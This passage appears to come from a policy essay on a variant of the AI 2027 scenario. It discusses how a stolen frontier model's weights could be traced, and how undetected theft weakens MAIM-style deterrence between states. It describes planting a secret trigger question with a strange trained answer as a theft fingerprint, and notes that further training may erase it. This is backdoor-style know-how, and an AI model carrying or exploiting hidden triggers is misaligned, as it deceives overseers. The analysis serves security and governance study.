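DeepCent's model might provide evidence of the theft. Even after further training, a stolen copy would probably still share many of Agent-2's quirks and mistakes. If American intelligence obtained DeepCent's weights, OpenBrain could compare them with its own saved versions of Agent-2. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, so the closest match might show roughly when the theft happened. Comparing only the models' answers would give much weaker evidence, because models trained on similar text can resemble each other without any theft.

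OpenBrain could prepare for this by training Agent-2 to give a strange answer to a secret question. If DeepCent's model gave the same answer, that would be strong evidence of theft. But someone would need to be able to ask DeepCent's model the question, and DeepCent's further training might have removed the answer.

### Deterrence and the hidden copy

Knowing how far a rival has got also matters for preventing a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. States would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed about to endanger their survival, and the threat would deter everyone from seeking such dominance. They call this MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja defend it against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

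The threat works only if states can tell when a project has become dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is a bigger problem than the three authors acknowledge. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* similarly argues that the limits on AI development are unclear and that nobody could monitor whether a state had crossed them. It also expresses doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a project.

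An undetected theft makes the monitoring problem worse. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips running for months, which a rival has some chance of noticing, but a state that steals a model skips that training run. In the altered AI 2027, the United States could count every chip in China correctly and still think DeepCent was too far behind to need deterring. China would have a much better idea of when to threaten the United States, because it has a spy in OpenBrain until August.
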